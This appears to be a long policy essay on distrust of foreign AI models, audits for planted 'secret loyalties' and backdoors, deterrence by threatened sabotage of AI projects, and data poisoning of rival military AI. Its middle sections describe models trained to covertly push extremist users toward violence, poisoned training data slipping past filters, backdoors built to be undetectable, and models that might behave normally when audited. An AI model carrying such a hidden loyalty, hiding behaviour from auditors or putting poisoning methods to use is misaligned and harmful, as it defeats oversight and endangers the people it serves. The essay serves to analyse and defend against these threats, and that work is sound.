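Suspicion had kept some companies away from Chinese models long before these studies. In May 2025, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that people vastly underestimated how many companies could not use Qwen or DeepSeek because the models came from China. He included companies that would run the models on their own machines and knew that the weights alone could not send anything to the models' creators (quoted in Willison, 2025). Because the training data was secret, these companies could not rule out that a model would add backdoors to the code it wrote.

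Others used Chinese models anyway. Luria reports that Airbnb's customer service ran on Qwen, that DoorDash wrote code with Moonshot's Kimi, and that the programming tool Cursor had built its own model on Kimi. In the year before March 2026, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Users downloaded Qwen3.8-Flash-Next more than three million times between its release in August and late October.

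The price helps explain why. Bork reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 cost nearly 60 times as much per unit of output as DeepSeek's best model, so a company that switched to DeepSeek would save about 98%. A saving that large can outweigh considerable suspicion for work where a hidden flaw would cause only moderate harm.

Most of these figures predate Cohere's announcement, so they cannot show how users reacted to it. Like Fedasiuk's figures, they do show that general suspicion had not stopped Chinese models from spreading. But download counts don't include companies that avoided the models, and suspicion may have slowed the growth considerably.

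Governments were more cautious. In the week before Cohere's announcement, the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. The order concerned another company and cannot have been a reaction to Cohere's report. Cohere then asked governments to say whether their restrictions on Chinese AI also applied to models running on government computers. Zhang said he did not want full regulation of such models and that companies should treat them like any program they download from the internet.

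Luria reports that US House committees were also investigating Airbnb, Cursor and DoorDash over their use of Chinese models.

The order to federal agencies resembles what Chinese officials did over the H20 chip. In both countries, officials were strictest about government work and left ordinary businesses more freedom.

Removing Chinese models also has a security drawback. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) argues that American companies and universities that lose access to Chinese open-source AI also lose the chance to test it and use it for their own security. Cohere, Hirundo and Check Point could run their tests because Alibaba had published its models' weights. Chinese researchers cannot examine Claude's weights, although a user could take Claude Code apart because it runs on the user's own computer.

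### Rivals with something to sell

Nearly every accuser in these disputes had something to gain. Alibaba's staff had to replace Anthropic's tools with Alibaba's own. Cohere sells AI models to governments and promoted its own security practices in its post about Qwen. It had presented one of its open models, in a press release carried by CIO Influence, as an answer to the concentration of open-source AI in a few countries, "namely China". Hirundo, whose business is fixing models, published a modified version of Qwen3-Coder along with its findings.

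Cohere's rivalry with Alibaba doesn't make its findings false, since competitors have both a motive to look for flaws and the skill to find them. Cohere also disclosed facts that hurt its case, including that the behaviour was rare and that repeating the prompt produced a normal result. A company that wanted only to frighten customers might have left these out. Cohere's factual account of the failed upload therefore deserves more trust than any suggestion that Alibaba planned it.

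The accusations differed most in how easily the accused company could settle them. Anthropic could remove the hidden check in one update, and users could inspect the new version to see whether it was gone. Alibaba could retrain Qwen to stop inventing upload addresses, but nobody could confirm from the new weights that the model had no other hidden behaviour. A competitor can therefore renew the suspicion with each new model, even if every earlier accusation turned out to have an innocent explanation.

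## Whether testing can find a planted loyalty

Researchers who plant a hidden behaviour in a model can measure how often auditors find it, which the companies that tested Qwen3.8 could not do. The results matter to B because the minister's accusation will trouble it as long as it has no good way to check whether the accusation is true.

### Why questions miss a rare behaviour

An auditor who can only question a model learns only how it responds to the questions asked. If a backdoor needs a trigger that the auditor never enters, the answers look like those of a sound model. If the trigger is a sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10<sup>20</sup> possible sequences, and an auditor who tried a million every second would need about three million years to try them all.

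The meaning of a conversation can trigger a planted loyalty, so an auditor who raises the right subject may come close to finding it without knowing the exact words. But the auditor still has to guess whom the model serves and in what situation.

Inspectors with access to the training data or the weights can look for a planted loyalty without triggering it. The training data contains the examples that taught the model its loyalty, and the weights must store the behaviour somewhere. Researchers call a test black-box if it uses only the model's answers and white-box if it examines the weights.

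### A loyalty to one politician

In May 2026 Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger published *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, the first test of this kind on a narrow loyalty. They trained Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters to favour one unnamed politician. When a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help the politician, the models encouraged the user, even towards violence. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants.

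The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations that met these conditions. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations about the same politician that did not meet them, and in at most 1% of conversations in which an extreme user supported someone else.

Lamerton and Roger then played the auditor, using five methods. They asked the model outright about its loyalty, wrote the beginning of its answer and let it continue, did the same with its private notes, removed the chat format so that the model extended a text, and let it write both sides of a conversation. Each method produced 30 responses per model at each of five levels of knowledge. The table gives the share of those 150 responses that revealed the loyalty.

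| What the auditor knew | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The conditions, but not the politician | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The politician, but not the conditions | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| The politician and the conditions | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

Knowing when the loyalty activates did not help auditors who didn't know whom it favoured. Once they knew which politician it favoured, the best result for any single method was 17%, from asking the 7-billion-parameter model directly.

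These low percentages slightly understate what an auditor could achieve. When the politician was known, each trained model produced between five and nine revealing responses, and the untrained versions produced none. A single such response could start an investigation. However, Lamerton and Roger could recognise the real ones because they knew which loyalty had been planted. An AI judge flagged 106 responses across all the models audited, and Lamerton and Roger rejected 35 of these by hand because the details didn't match the loyalty. Models under this kind of pressure often invent hidden objectives, and B's engineers, who wouldn't know the loyalty in advance, could easily mistake an invented one for a real one.

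The researchers also used Petri, an autonomous AI auditing agent. It could not reliably tell trained models from untrained ones until it was given both the politician and the conditions. The loyalty then appeared in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the trained models, but the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations. An auditor therefore has to compare the suspected beneficiary with others. When Lamerton and Roger did this with the 7-billion-parameter model and the five simpler methods, 18% of responses showed loyalty to the right politician, compared with 4% to 8% for four other politicians.

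In principle, an auditor could run this comparison for every plausible beneficiary and condition. With 50 of each and 20 conversations per combination, that would take 50,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider a search over even a moderately broad range too expensive. A state that fears losing a war could probably pay for 50,000 conversations, but its list might not include the condition that triggers the loyalty.

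The minister said only that somebody outside B's chain of command could use the override. This puts B's auditors in the situation near the top of the table, where nothing worked. If the minister had named the beneficiary, B would have had a better chance of finding a real loyalty. An accuser who wants B's doubts to last should therefore be vague. Being vague is also easier for an accuser who invented the charge.

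### Screening the training data

Lamerton and Roger tested a different approach on three more models, whose training data contained smaller shares of the poisoned conversations that teach the loyalty. Black-box audits did even worse on these models. When auditors knew which politician was involved, no method revealed the loyalty in more than about 3% of responses.

An AI monitor rated 100 random conversations from each of the three datasets on how concerning they were, from 1 to 5. It was not told what to look for.

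| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

This is much better than questioning the finished model, because a human reader can identify the loyalty from even one poisoned conversation. The numbers are very small, though, and the top rating probably missed more than half of the poisoned conversations in the samples. About 2% of the clean conversations also received the top rating. At that rate, a clean dataset of a million conversations would produce about 20,000 false alarms.

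A careful attacker would also use less poison, so screening works best against one who doesn't expect it. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that even if poison made up only about three millionths of the data, a filter that removed 99.9% of the poisoned text could still let through enough for a simple backdoor in a very large model. They also describe an experiment in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even when given exact details of the attack.

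### Looking inside the model

Lamerton and Roger did not try white-box tests. The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, studied them for several years in a programme called TrojAI. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. One looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights. It is fast but works best on small models, especially when the inspector has similar models for comparison. The other, trigger inversion, works backwards from the model to reconstruct an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It needs much more computing power but did better as models grew.

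In a TrojAI round on large language models, the best detectors from four teams perfectly separated clean models from backdoored ones whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried the same detectors on a dozen models with less reliable triggers, the worst result fell to roughly random guessing. In an earlier round, on models that answer questions about a text, less reliable triggers had made little difference to detection. The loyalty in Lamerton and Roger's study appeared 70% of the time, so it would have counted as unreliable by the 95% standard.

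Auditors with more access to a model do not always find its hidden goals. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and had an AI agent investigate them. The agent succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58% with the best extra tool, which used another AI model to produce many varied prompts. White-box tools, which use a model's internals, helped with the models that were easiest to audit but made the agent slightly worse on those trained most strongly against disclosure. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded about 22% of the time on the hardest group.

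These rates are far above zero partly because some of the behaviours, such as constant flattery, show up in ordinary conversation. All 56 models had something to find, so the results don't show how often the agent would accuse a sound model. Such false accusations could be a serious problem for B. One white-box tool, meant to make models more honest, often led them to report faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

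People did better in at least one earlier exercise, described by Sheshadri and colleagues, in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, the successful teams had the weights and the training data, while the team that failed could only question the model. Four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access contributed.

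### Why nobody can prove that an override is absent

Testing can prove that a model has a backdoor by finding a trigger that works, but it can't prove that the model has none, however many tests come back clean. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) concludes that "under standard cryptographic assumptions, detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". Classifiers are models that sort inputs into categories, such as "target" and "not a target", and an attacker can build a backdoor into one so that finding it would be as hard as breaking well-established cryptography. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) addresses the same problem for language models, including when the inspector has all the weights.

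Given these results, B cannot expect a general test that would clear any system of any override. Testing can still detect some backdoors, and TrojAI's teams found many.

A positive result can also be ambiguous. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop weaknesses on their own, such as learning to associate cows with grass, and that attackers may be able to exploit these weaknesses as they would planted triggers. B's engineers could find such a weakness in a model nobody had tampered with. It would be worth fixing, but they might wrongly take it as proof that the minister was right.

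B could instead try to show that its training was clean. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep records detailed enough for auditors to repeat a training run. However, current training rarely gives exactly the same result twice, and a full record of every step would require enormous storage. A simpler measure is to compare the weights in use with a digital fingerprint of the approved version. That would catch a swap like the one in Juniper's firewalls but would not show that the approved version was sound. B also has to set up these measures before the minister speaks, because it cannot create the records afterward.

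### The case that the threat is addressable

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, acknowledges that current defences are weak. It argues that the threat is serious because researchers have already built loyalties that evade black-box audits, and because something similar has appeared in a model on the market. In July 2025, Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions, behaviour that xAI called unintended.

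On this view, the threat can be addressed because a loyalty must favour somebody in particular, so testers can check whether a model treats one country or leader differently from comparable ones. Lamerton and Roger's results give this argument some support, since detection first rose above zero when testers knew who the politician was. The argument seems stronger for B than for an auditor of a public chatbot. B can probably list the dozen or so states that might want to disable its drones, whereas a chatbot could be loyal to any of thousands of politicians and executives.

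*A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a summary of the paper, sets out five lines of work:

- building test models with a wider range of loyalties;
- trying existing detection methods on them;
- finding out which ways of planting a loyalty are practical;
- making sure that nobody has compromised the safety monitors as well;
- learning to detect and remove a loyalty without knowing its trigger.

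The agenda could also help attackers. In a comment below the summary, one of the researchers behind it suggests publishing studies of models with planted loyalties without explaining how to make such models. The history of Dual EC suggests that the method is the right detail to withhold.

In a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Banerjee and Aarne say they want the US government to pay expert teams to attack AI companies' defences. Intelligence agencies would try to break into the infrastructure, and private specialists would try to tamper with models on separate test systems. The precedent is a 1997 exercise in which an NSA team exposed weaknesses across government networks using only publicly available tools. The government would classify the detailed results to keep adversaries from using them as a guide.

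They also propose that NIST issue voluntary security standards, that AI developers and intelligence agencies exchange warnings through a centre, and that new research programmes study how to detect tampering, secure infrastructure and use AI that nobody fully trusts. These measures should make future overrides harder to plant, but they would do little for a state that already has a suspect system and may need it soon.

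For that state, the most useful advice in Banerjee and Aarne is to limit and monitor what the AI does and to buy from several developers, so that one model can check another. If two models must agree before a drone fires, an override in only one cannot make the drone attack the wrong target. But B would be more exposed to a kill switch, because an override in either model could stop the drone from firing.

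### Would a state do better than these researchers?

The May 2026 study was done by two researchers working with small models, so it may tell us little about a deliberate effort by a state. Banerjee and Aarne estimate that the most capable states could put 1,000 people and nearly $1 billion into a top-priority operation. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a post by a co-author of the IAPS report, predicts that several states will have secret insiders at the leading AI companies by the time AI research is automated.

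A state could probably plant a loyalty that is harder to find than those researchers have planted. Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that a well-resourced attacker could make a loyalty like theirs work more reliably. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training like theirs leaves unusually clear traces in a model, so their models may be easier to audit than one with a real planted loyalty. A more capable model might also recognise an audit and act normally during it.

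But a state defending itself would do better too. Lamerton and Roger used ten prompts per method at each level of knowledge. B's engineers could use millions, along with the weights and whatever training data they have. They would also have more chances to notice a more ambitious loyalty, which makes the model act at every opportunity, than one triggered only by a rare situation. The study shows that current black-box audits can miss even a fairly modest attempt, but it provides little evidence about who would win a contest between two governments.

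It is also unclear how well any of this applies to drones. TrojAI's teams found that methods that worked on one kind of AI, such as image recognition, often failed on another.

### What weak and strong tests do to suspicion

If an audit finds nothing whether or not a model has a planted loyalty, a clean result should not change B's mind. To justify flying its drones again, B would need to catch about a third of overrides, and it could not count on doing so with only black-box tests and a vague accusation. The minister's accusation would therefore keep B's drones grounded even if it were false, and B could do nothing to clear them.

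Convincing others that the drones are sound is harder still. B would say they were sound whether or not it was true, so neighbours would want an independent inspection. Approval from foreign inspectors who could only question the model would be weak evidence, but giving them the weights would risk theft and might show a future enemy where the model is weak.

The Foundation for American Innovation wants Congress to create an evaluator outside the executive branch. It suggests that regular audits would benefit AI companies, because a company pressed by an official to add a backdoor could reply that auditors would detect it. For now, that reply would often be untrue, especially if the auditors could not see the weights and training data.

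With strong tests, B could find a real override, remove it and rely on its drones again, so suspicion would restrain B only for as long as the work took. B could also expose a false accusation, which would make bluffing riskier for A. But B might be unable to fully remove an override it found. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, and B might have to go back to an older model or train a new one.

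Strong tests would also help intruders, because trigger inversion produces an input that sets off the hidden behaviour, which is what an intruder wants. Whether better tests make B safer therefore depends on who can run them.

A state that trained its own model is in the best position to test it for a planted loyalty, because it has the training data and the weights, and its enemies may have neither. It loses part of this advantage if it started from somebody else's model, because it then knows only what it added. A state that uses a model on a supplier's servers may only be able to ask the model questions, unless the supplier grants more access.

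A buyer of open weights can run white-box tests but usually cannot see the training data. Any intelligence service can download the same weights and run those tests in private. If B's drones use such a model, the minister's broadcast starts a race to find the override. B has no technical advantage in that race, although it can ground the drones at any time.

An outsider with neither the weights nor the data can at most query the model, and B is unlikely to let outsiders query the model that flies its drones. B's neighbours therefore cannot run their own tests when they judge whether its threats are still credible, so the accusation may keep affecting how they treat B long after B's engineers have determined whether it is true.

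## Proposals to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage

If no test can prove that an AI system is free of tampering, a threat to tamper with one is hard to dismiss. A well-known proposal for keeping the peace between AI powers relies on such threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that rival states would hold back from a bid for AI dominance because each could sabotage the other's project. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

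MAIM mainly concerns AI that a state is still building, and the minister's accusation concerns AI already in service, but both depend on a state holding back because its AI might fail.

### Why a state would threaten sabotage

The argument starts from superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. A state that was the only one to have it might invent weapons so quickly that its rivals' nuclear arsenals no longer protected them. Its promises to use the technology peacefully would not reassure them, so they would have strong reason to stop the project early.

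In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that sabotage would be most clearly justified against an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help and design their own successors. Hendrycks and Khoja think outsiders could disrupt one because the data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, most laboratories have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

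China might not see the danger this way. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists as MAIM's first premise that China would expect near-total disempowerment if only the United States had superintelligence. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that one country would pull so far ahead, since China was only about six months behind when they wrote and could steal American models. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one.

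### The ladder from covert interference to missiles

Under MAIM, sabotage escalates in steps so that a rival has chances to back down. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique by David Abecassis at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes four kinds of attack.

The mildest proposed threat is covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run. It can deter only a rival that expects it. Abecassis doubts that it would do lasting damage, because developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier copy. This is a good objection to crude sabotage but a weaker one to a backdoor, which such monitoring would probably miss.

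An open cyberattack sends a clearer message, but it has to destroy enough to matter. Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have. AI hardware is spread across sites with different equipment and operators, and the victim could switch off the power before the attack had spread far.

Missile strikes on data centres require the attacker to know which buildings matter and to accept a risk of war. The victim may still rebuild or move the work elsewhere. The attacker could escalate further by hitting targets unrelated to AI. Such attacks would punish the state for pursuing the project rather than make the project fail, and the threat is believable only if the attacker would rather fight than see the project succeed.

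A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why critics think sabotage of the project alone is too weak a threat. Suppose a state gains 100 if it wins the race and loses the 10 it has spent if its project is ruined. By the reasoning behind B's reliance threshold, it should go ahead unless the chance of ruin is above 100/110, or about 91%. Abecassis expects sabotage to cause delays, which is far short of a 91% chance of ruin. If rivals also threatened to inflict a loss of 100 as punishment, the threshold would fall to about 48%, but the confrontation would be much more dangerous.

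In a related objection quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argue that a state loses its project whether it halts the work or a rival sabotages it, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that rivals can limit their threats to the riskiest methods. This gives the state a reason to stop racing, because it can still pursue a slower, tolerated kind of AI development. If that alternative were worth 60, the state in the example would give up the race once the chance of ruin passed about 36%.

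### From a threatened project to a doubted weapon

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the risk of sabotage can deter even if nobody can tell who carried it out, and that "ambiguity can be an asset". Both claims would help the minister, because if they are right, A needn't prove who holds the key to B's drones or explain how the override works.

The proposals do not apply these claims to weapons already in service, or argue that an accusation of a hidden override would stop a state from using them. That conclusion requires a further inference: a state told that its AI may already be compromised cannot be sure the system will work when needed, so it may avoid any action that depends on it.

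The inference is in one way stronger than the argument it extends, because drones that turn around can lose a battle, while a sabotaged project wastes money and time. In the earlier example, a 25% chance of betrayal was enough for B to ground its fleet, whereas it would take a 91% chance of ruin to stop the racing state. Both arguments apply if the sabotage leaves a secret loyalty in the finished AI. Suppose B feared that its superintelligence would serve A, and that B would lose 300 as a result. B should then stop at a 25% chance of such a loyalty, even though it would continue the same project despite a much larger risk of ordinary sabotage.

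In another way the inference is weaker, because under MAIM the rival can comply by avoiding a certain kind of research, whereas the minister gives B no way to comply.

The kind of sabotage also determines whether a state should announce that it can carry it out. If China said openly that its missiles can reach an American data centre, the data centre would be no safer. By Green and Long's tests, China should usually advertise such missiles but hide a backdoor in an American model. This is a problem for MAIM because a missile strike, though safe to advertise, is also the threat that a cautious leader would be most reluctant to carry out.

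An unannounced backdoor can deter only a rival that already assumes its AI has been compromised. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely prepare attacks on rivals' technology. The more B already believes this about A, the less it learns from a general statement that A can sabotage AI. B learns more from the minister's statement because it names a particular system.

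Carrying out the threat can also weaken later threats. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* asks whether states would run out of ways to sabotage one another as each attack led the victim to strengthen its defences.

### Where to draw the line

Three of Abecassis's seven conditions for deterrence concern red lines. The rival must be unable to do what is forbidden without crossing the line, the other side must be able to see the crossing, and both must know where the line is. He thinks MAIM has trouble meeting all three.

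AI takes over research gradually, so a state can advance a little each month without doing anything that obviously justifies an attack. General progress also brings forbidden abilities along with permitted ones, since a model that is better at programming is probably better at AI research too. Developers can also improve a finished model considerably with further training and better tools. They often cannot predict the result, and a foreign government has to estimate it with less information.

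Hendrycks and Khoja say that a recursion is a usable line because most projections expect it to take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also say that deterrence doesn't require precise lines. American generals have said that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the US power grid.

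The power grid is not a very good comparison. Everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas a recursion could begin inside a data centre with no visible change from outside. The grid may also have survived for other reasons, such as the difficulty of attacking it or the lack of a war that would make an attack worthwhile. But Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a state can leave its response uncertain and still tell its rival what not to do.

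### Telling a bid for dominance from ordinary work

Even an agreed limit is useless if other states can't detect violations. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states would watch computing power, chips and data centres and could miss advances in algorithms, model designs or efficient use of data. His example is DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which surprised American policymakers because it needed much less hardware than they expected.

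A state might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence, or it might miss a real breakthrough until it was too late. False alarms could be common. Suppose that 5% of large projects are bids for dominance, and that spies flag 90% of those but also 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 projects, they would flag 45 real bids and 95 harmless projects. A state that attacked every flagged project would be wrong about two times in three.

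Rehman makes a similar point in an essay on nuclear weapons and superintelligence for the Modern War Institute at West Point. In 1949, American and British aircraft with paper filters collected radioactive particles from the first Soviet atomic test. Even then, some senior American officials refused to believe that the Soviets had the bomb until they saw further intelligence. Rehman expects there to be no equivalent of those filters for detecting superintelligence, and thinks governments may take a while to accept that it exists.

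Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states use the threat of sabotage to demand them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs inspections to know whether its rival has crossed the line, but needs a believable threat about the line to get them. Hendrycks and Khoja think that states would accept inspections because the alternative is so frightening. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes some precedent in the Treaty on Open Skies, which allowed countries to fly reconnaissance aircraft over one another's territory. But reconnaissance crews can count tanks and buildings from the air, while inspectors might fail to find a hidden override in a model, just as the auditors failed to find planted loyalties.

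### Whether the threats would start a war

Wildeford and Delaney consider it a major problem that the victim can threaten the saboteur in turn. In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the US said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. If Chinese leaders believed this, they might prefer the risk of American superintelligence to the risk of nuclear war, and leave the American project alone.

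A formal model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps explain why the logic of nuclear deterrence does not transfer easily. Suppose a state considers a nuclear first strike. Let π be the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of the attempt. The strike is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than

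(I + (1 − π)D)/π.

If D is 1,000, I is 10 and π is 0.1, the prize would have to exceed 9,100. If π were 0.9, a prize of about 122 would be enough. So weapons that survive a first strike make attacking unattractive, and both sides can wait.

In the model's race to human-level AI, waiting is dangerous because the winner dominates everyone else, leaving the loser no way to retaliate. If the leader loses control of its AI, the state that waited suffers the catastrophe too.

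Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM does not work by retaliation, and compare it to attacks on Iran's nuclear programme, which aimed to stop a weapon before it existed. That answers the complaint that MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence, but a state that threatens prevention must act before the rival's project succeeds, rather than waiting to be attacked as it could if it threatened retaliation.

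They also argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from superintelligence itself. Without agreed steps and warnings, a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might go straight to war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, partly agree. They oppose racing to build human-level AI and think the race also raises the risk of nuclear war, but they cannot say whether it is more dangerous than deterrence. They expect deterrence to be temporary at best, because better algorithms will eventually make large data centres unnecessary, but they think it might buy time for safety research and international agreements.

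Abecassis offers a small piece of evidence that sabotage need not lead to war. In the tabletop exercises he describes, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret. This slowed AI development on both sides, but he had yet to see it stop development. The sample is small, and players in a game do not face the real consequences of misjudging the other side.

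### Hiding, hardening and acting early

Threatening sabotage can also make the target harder to deter. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States protects its AI projects, makes their progress hard for outsiders to judge, and promises massive retaliation against any saboteur. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules. Arnold adds that a state might spread false information to make its AI look less advanced. This would be sensible for the state but would leave everyone worse off, because its rivals would learn to distrust reassuring evidence.

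Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became resistant to hacking and other covert interference, rivals could threaten them only with missiles. If states also hid their projects, one of them might fire at a data centre it wrongly believed held the enemy's most advanced system. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* concludes that security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to spy and sabotage. It is hard to imagine a government choosing that level of security for its most valuable technology, or achieving it if it tried.

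Hendrycks and Khoja see some benefit in a rival's efforts to protect itself, because those efforts use money and talent that the rival could have put into research. They also think that a state which refuses inspections and hardens its projects despite several warnings has shown hostile intentions. The first claim is reasonable, but the second is doubtful, because a state would take much the same measures if it only feared thieves. After the minister's broadcast, B would have good reason to close its update servers to outsiders and move its engineers to a guarded site, but A's intelligence agencies could see this as preparation for war.

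Fear of sabotage can also make a state act early. Arnold imagines each side deciding to attack first because it expects the other to attack once the other believes a breakthrough is near. B has less reason to hurry, since it cannot be sure that its drones would work even if it attacked today. Unless it expected somebody to use the override soon, it would do better to wait and repair them.

Some researchers would rather reduce the effect of sabotage than threaten it. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) also relies on resilience to deter conflict over AI. For B, resilience could mean keeping crews and older weapons that can fight without the suspect model. An override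 would then give its holder less advantage, and B could ground its drones without expecting to lose the war.

### A classified policy and a vaguer public one

In July 2026, a group of AI security specialists proposed in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) that the United States adopt an official deterrence policy to protect American AI from theft, sabotage and coercion. They did not propose threatening anyone else's AI. A detailed, largely classified document would guide the government's decisions, and a short, deliberately less specific public statement would influence what adversaries expect. Possible responses include economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences.

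This policy would work against MAIM, at least where the United States is the target, because it would discourage the attacks that MAIM requires rivals to threaten. A government could in principle pursue both by protecting its models from theft while leaving certain projects open to a rival's sabotage, but this would be hard to explain in a short public statement.

Keeping the details classified and the public statement vague seems sensible because it leaves room to respond in proportion and protects intelligence sources. It works because the forbidden act is still clear. An adversary that reads "do not steal our model weights" knows what to avoid even if it does not know the penalty.

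Gekker and colleagues also warn that officially naming AI systems as strategic targets could advertise their value and vulnerability, and so encourage attacks. Few policy proposals come this close to the claim that publicizing a weakness invites people to exploit it. Gekker and colleagues raise the risk as something for whoever drafts the statement to consider, and they cite no attack that happened this way. The risk should be larger for a statement like the minister's, which singles out one weapon.

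### Data poisoning as a weapon

The proposals so far treat sabotage mainly as a threat, but Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, wants the United States to carry it out. In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), he argues for secretly corrupting the data that rivals such as China and Russia use to train military AI, including in peacetime. A drone trained on the corrupted data might mistake American vehicles for something else. Conti thinks recruiting an engineer on the other side is the surest method, though also the hardest and riskiest. Slow, cumulative poisoning or a dormant backdoor would be harder to detect.

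American law allows such covert action if the president formally approves it and Congress is notified. Conti would also apply the principles of the law of war, though he does not think they bind such operations in peacetime. For example, he would have planners choose military targets and design triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations.

Conti expects much of the benefit to come from doubt. An enemy that mistrusts its targeting software may hesitate, make mistakes or go back to slower human decisions. If it keeps using the software, the software performs worse. By his account, the United States gains in both cases. But he gives no example of an army that reacted in either way, and both reactions could turn out badly for the attacker.

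If B returns to human judgement and requires an officer to confirm every target, its drones will attack more slowly, which benefits A. But the officer may also notice when a drone misidentifies a vehicle, which is the error the poison was meant to cause. A's success at spreading doubt would then protect B from the flaw A spent years planting. Human checks would do less against a kill switch, because confirming targets doesn't get a disabled drone flying again.

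B might also replace the drones with something cruder, such as massed rocket fire, which could leave A worse off. Suppose the drones would have inflicted a loss of 8 on A. If B keeps them under close human control and they inflict 5, A gains 3 from B's doubt. If B turns to rockets that inflict 10, A is worse off by 2, and civilians near the targets probably suffer more too. An attacker that wants to benefit from doubt therefore needs to know what the enemy will use instead.

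The remaining possibility is that B keeps using a poisoned system. Conti counts B's greater risk of "operational miscalculation" as a benefit. That makes some sense in the middle of a war, when the mistake might be a wasted missile. Before a war, a reconnaissance system might mistake an exercise for an invasion, and B could attack A in response. Conti recognises the related danger that B could blame the United States if a corrupted system killed civilians, especially if B had found signs of tampering.

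Secret poisoning is also an awkward way to spread doubt, because B will not distrust a system until it learns that something is wrong. American law defines covert action as action the government does not openly acknowledge, so Washington could not easily use a particular operation as a public threat. The minister's broadcast would spread doubt much more cheaply, without any poisoning, but it would have no effect if B ignored it.

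Conti expects rivals to use data poisoning against the United States too, and he considers it especially exposed because its military uses open-source, commercial and foreign-derived data. He also concedes that poisoning could erode trust in AI worldwide. A country that depends on AI more than its enemies do could lose more from that erosion of trust than it gained from their hesitation.

In the Modern War Institute essay, Rehman raises the more serious possibility that, in very capable AI connected to nuclear forces, a steady stream of corrupted data could damage the features that keep the system under control, even if the attacker only wanted to confuse it. He suggests that nuclear powers might eventually agree, openly or tacitly, to ban some kinds of meddling. They would have trouble verifying compliance, since no test can rule out hidden tampering.
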